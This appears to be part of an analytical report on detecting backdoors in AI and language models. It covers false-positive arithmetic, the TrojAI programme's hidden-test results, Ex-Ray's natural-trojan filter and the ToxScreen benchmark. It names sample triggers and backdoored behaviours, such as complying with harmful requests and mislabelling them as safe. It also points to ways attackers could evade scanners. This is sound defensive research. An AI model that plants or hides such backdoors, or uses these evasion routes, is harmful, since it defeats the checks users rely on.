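Nobody knows how common backdoors are in public model repositories, but suppose for illustration that one model in 1,000 has a backdoor, and that a detector finds 88% of the backdoored models and flags 2% of the clean ones. The Microsoft scanner found about 88% (36 of 41) on its fixed-output task, and its 13 clean results are compatible with a false-positive rate of 2%.

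| | Models | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored | 100 | 88 | 12 |
| Clean | 99,900 | 1,998 | 97,902 |

Of the 2,086 flagged models, 88 (about 4%) have a backdoor, so deleting every flagged model would remove about 23 clean ones for each backdoored one.

The false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.09% for half of the alarms to be correct. Demonstrating such a rate would require testing about 3,400 clean models without an alarm, far more than any detector in the table has been tested on.

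A second scan of the flagged models would help a good deal if its errors were independent of the first scan's. With the same error rates, it would flag 77 of the 88 backdoored models and 40 of the 1,998 clean ones, so about two-thirds of the remaining alarms would be correct. Two text detectors are unlikely to be independent, though, because the same class-associated words can cause errors in both.

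About one in 8,200 unflagged models has a backdoor, compared with one in 1,000 models before screening. This assumes that the detector finds 88% of the backdoors attackers plant. It would find far fewer if attackers used types of backdoor it had never encountered, or cryptographic backdoors that no efficient query-only detector can find.

### TrojAI's hidden test models

Independent testing can at least stop a detector's developers from controlling the test models. The US Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA) made such testing part of TrojAI, a programme for developing backdoor detectors that began work in 2020. In the programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) count 19,264 models built for TrojAI, about half of them with backdoors. The largest had nine billion parameters.

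In each round, the organisers published some models for practice and kept others secret. Research teams submitted finished programs, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology ran these on the secret models without internet access, so teams could not inspect a secret model and adjust their answers by hand. But teams could resubmit about every 12 hours and use each score to improve the next attempt. In most rounds, the organisers kept another hidden set to check for overfitting.

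The table gives AUROCs from the text rounds for detectors that reconstruct triggers or targets. A dash means the results for that round list no such score.

| Round | Secret test models | Purdue | Indiana | SRI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, March 2021 | 504 | 0.94 | 0.95 | – |
| Sentiment, April 2021 | 480 | 0.94 | 0.79 | – |
| Names in text, May 2021 | 384 | 0.92 | 0.83 | – |
| Question answering, September 2021 | 360 | 0.92 | 0.84 | – |
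| Text summary round, January 2022 | 420 | 0.92 | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| Language models, April 2024 | 12 | 1.00 | – | 1.00 |

These rankings are good, but the detectors could still raise many false alarms. If the scores of clean and backdoored models followed normal distributions with the same spread, a detector with an AUROC of 0.94 would find only about 56% of backdoored models at a false-positive rate of 2%. The real distributions may differ.

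The perfect scores on language models come from only 12 test models. If six of them had backdoors, random scores would separate the two groups perfectly only once in 924 attempts, so luck is unlikely to explain both teams' results. But six clean models are too few to rule out a false-positive rate as high as 39%, and this round had no further hidden test set.

The backdoors in that round were also easy to expose. One trigger was "mercury laboratory thermometer", and a backdoored model given only "mercury" would supply the other two words. BAIT, which the Purdue team used, depends on the same kind of predictability in the target text. The organisers later kept a fixed word or phrase as the trigger but varied the target text. They trained models to answer the user's question and then drift into an advertisement for an invented product, worded differently in each answer.

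Reese and colleagues say that TrojAI also didn't explore text triggers that change a whole text, such as a writing style. Its text triggers were words and short phrases inserted into the input. The image rounds covered a broader range, including colour filters over the whole picture, triggers that worked only on one class and triggers that worked only in one part of the image. Speed became a problem when TrojAI moved to models that locate several objects in a picture. In one of these rounds, teams had ten minutes per model, while Neural Cleanse and similar scanners needed about 50 hours.

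#### False alarms without an attacker

False positives were a major problem throughout the programme. A detector can mistake an ordinary classification error, or an adversarial pattern that works on many images, for a backdoor. The organisers therefore tried to make their models accurate and resistant to adversarial changes, which probably made the clean ones easier to identify as clean than many models in public use.

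Some clean models also had what Reese and colleagues call natural trojans, shortcuts that the model learned from unpoisoned data. If the cows in the training photographs always stand on grass, a patch of grass may be enough to make the model classify an image as a cow. An attacker could exploit such a shortcut even though nobody planted it. Flagging it is a false positive if the user wants to know whether someone tampered with the model, but a useful finding if the user wants to know whether the model is safe to deploy.

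The Purdue team's Ex-Ray tries to separate the two cases. Suppose a scanner has found a trigger that turns class V into class T. Ex-Ray proceeds as follows:

1. It takes clean images of both classes and looks for the smallest set of neurons that distinguishes them. Copying these neurons' values from T images to V images must make the model answer T, and copying them the other way must make it answer V.
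2. It repeats the search with V images and the same V images carrying the trigger.
3. If the two sets of neurons overlap substantially, it treats the trigger as natural.

The Ex-Ray paper reports that its method raised the overall accuracy of Neural Cleanse by 25% and that of another scanner, ABS, by 17% to 41%. An attacker could try to design a trigger that uses the natural differences between two classes, which might lead Ex-Ray to dismiss a real backdoor.

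#### Weaker backdoors

The organisers had also trained models whose backdoors worked too rarely to qualify for the official rounds. Among the question-answering models, most of these scored between 0.1 and 0.4 on triggered inputs, whereas official models had to score above 0.75. The detectors still performed almost as well on the weaker models, with a median loss in AUROC of less than 0.05.

The results were much worse on language models. The test used 12 models in which every trigger worked less than 95% of the time. Four detectors that had perfect AUROCs in the official round varied widely on these weaker backdoors, and the worst of them did about as well as random guessing.

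Reese and colleagues found that detectors tolerated changes in architecture and source data but were very sensitive to training settings, such as the learning rate and the number of passes through the data. In their summary, they call traditional methods obsolete for today's large language models. The programme's own tests don't support so strong a claim, since the few models it tested were small and some detectors perfectly separated the backdoored ones from the clean ones. But those perfect scores don't show that the detectors would work on larger models or subtler triggers.

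### Searching for triggers in ToxScreen

A 2026 benchmark focuses on language models. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, a workshop paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), reports that some techniques could flag poisoned models but none reliably uncovered the backdoors. *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) describes the full version of the benchmark, which has about 800 models of one to 70 billion parameters. The backdoors make a model comply with harmful requests, label them as safe, adopt a hostile tone or disparage a particular person. The triggers include the word "pls", a sentence about the year, names for Joe Biden and writing full of youth slang.

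Their defender has the weights and knows which behaviour to look for, but has no training data and no clean version of the model. The simplest method they tried was a look-up. They added the planted trigger to a list of about 24,000 random tokens, put each candidate into about 150 prompts and ranked the candidates by attack success rate. The real trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 cases and in the top three in 17.

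A real defender wouldn't know the trigger and so couldn't add it to the list. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, a random list of 24,000 would include a given single-token trigger only about 19% of the time. Testing the whole vocabulary would take about 19 million prompts and would still miss most triggers of several tokens. The look-up therefore shows that a planted trigger often stands out once a defender tests it, but finding the trigger is harder.

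Hughes and colleagues also tried three gradient-based search methods, but none recovered a planted trigger. The methods instead found jailbreaks, inputs that make a model do what it normally refuses to do, whether or not it has a backdoor.

Jailbreaks also make the look-up less reliable. In one Llama model with eight billion parameters, the trigger worked 97% of the time, but half of the other candidates worked at least 53% of the time. In a Qwen model that labelled requests as safe or unsafe, 97% of random tokens changed the label, so the trigger's first-place rank was uninformative. In another Qwen model, the trigger ranked 345th. Hughes and colleagues write that the look-up recovers the trigger wherever the backdoor is effective, a claim that is too strong given these cases.

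#### Separating triggers from jailbreaks

To tell the two apart, they measure how a candidate affects the link between the input and the weights that produce a behaviour such as refusal. They start with a number B, which says how strongly the model's activations point in the direction associated with refusal. Then they compute

M = ∂²B / ∂θ∂x,

where θ stands for the weights of the last few layers and x for the input. M describes how a small change in the input alters B's sensitivity to each weight, and its largest singular value, σ₁, gives the strength of this effect in the direction where it is greatest. The score of a candidate c is

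ρ(c) = σ₁ with c / σ₁ without c.

Hughes and colleagues expect a planted trigger to bypass the refusal mechanism, producing a low ratio, and a jailbreak to lower the mechanism's output without bypassing it. They kept candidates that worked at least 30% of the time and had a ratio of 0.80 or less. This filter removed most jailbreaks and kept nearly all planted triggers.

The evidence for this filter is limited. For the planted triggers, the plot has only one point per model size, each an average over several attacks. The method description also sets the cutoff at 0.70, and a cutoff adjusted after seeing the results usually does worse on new models. In the companion post by Hughes, Xing and colleagues, *can we find whether models have been backdoored*, a scan combining this measure with the refusal score recovered the trigger in 42% of cases.

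Some signs pointed to tampering without revealing the trigger. Many of the backdoored models were unusually easy to jailbreak, and their accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of truthful answers, changed by up to ten percentage points. Hughes and colleagues suggest monitoring such scores, but they measured the change against a copy of the same model fine-tuned on clean data, which the defender they assume doesn't have. Ordinary fine-tuning may also shift these scores, so setting a cutoff would require testing many harmless models.

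#### What counts as a backdoor

They assume that the defender knows the harmful behaviour, partly to limit false positives. The companion post gives the example of putting "Respond Spanish:" before a text. The phrase reliably changes what the model does, much as a trigger would, but it is a normal instruction. A scanner that looked for any phrase with a strong effect would find thousands of these in every capable model. Naming the behaviour in advance avoids most of these false positives, but misses backdoors whose purpose the defender hasn't thought of.
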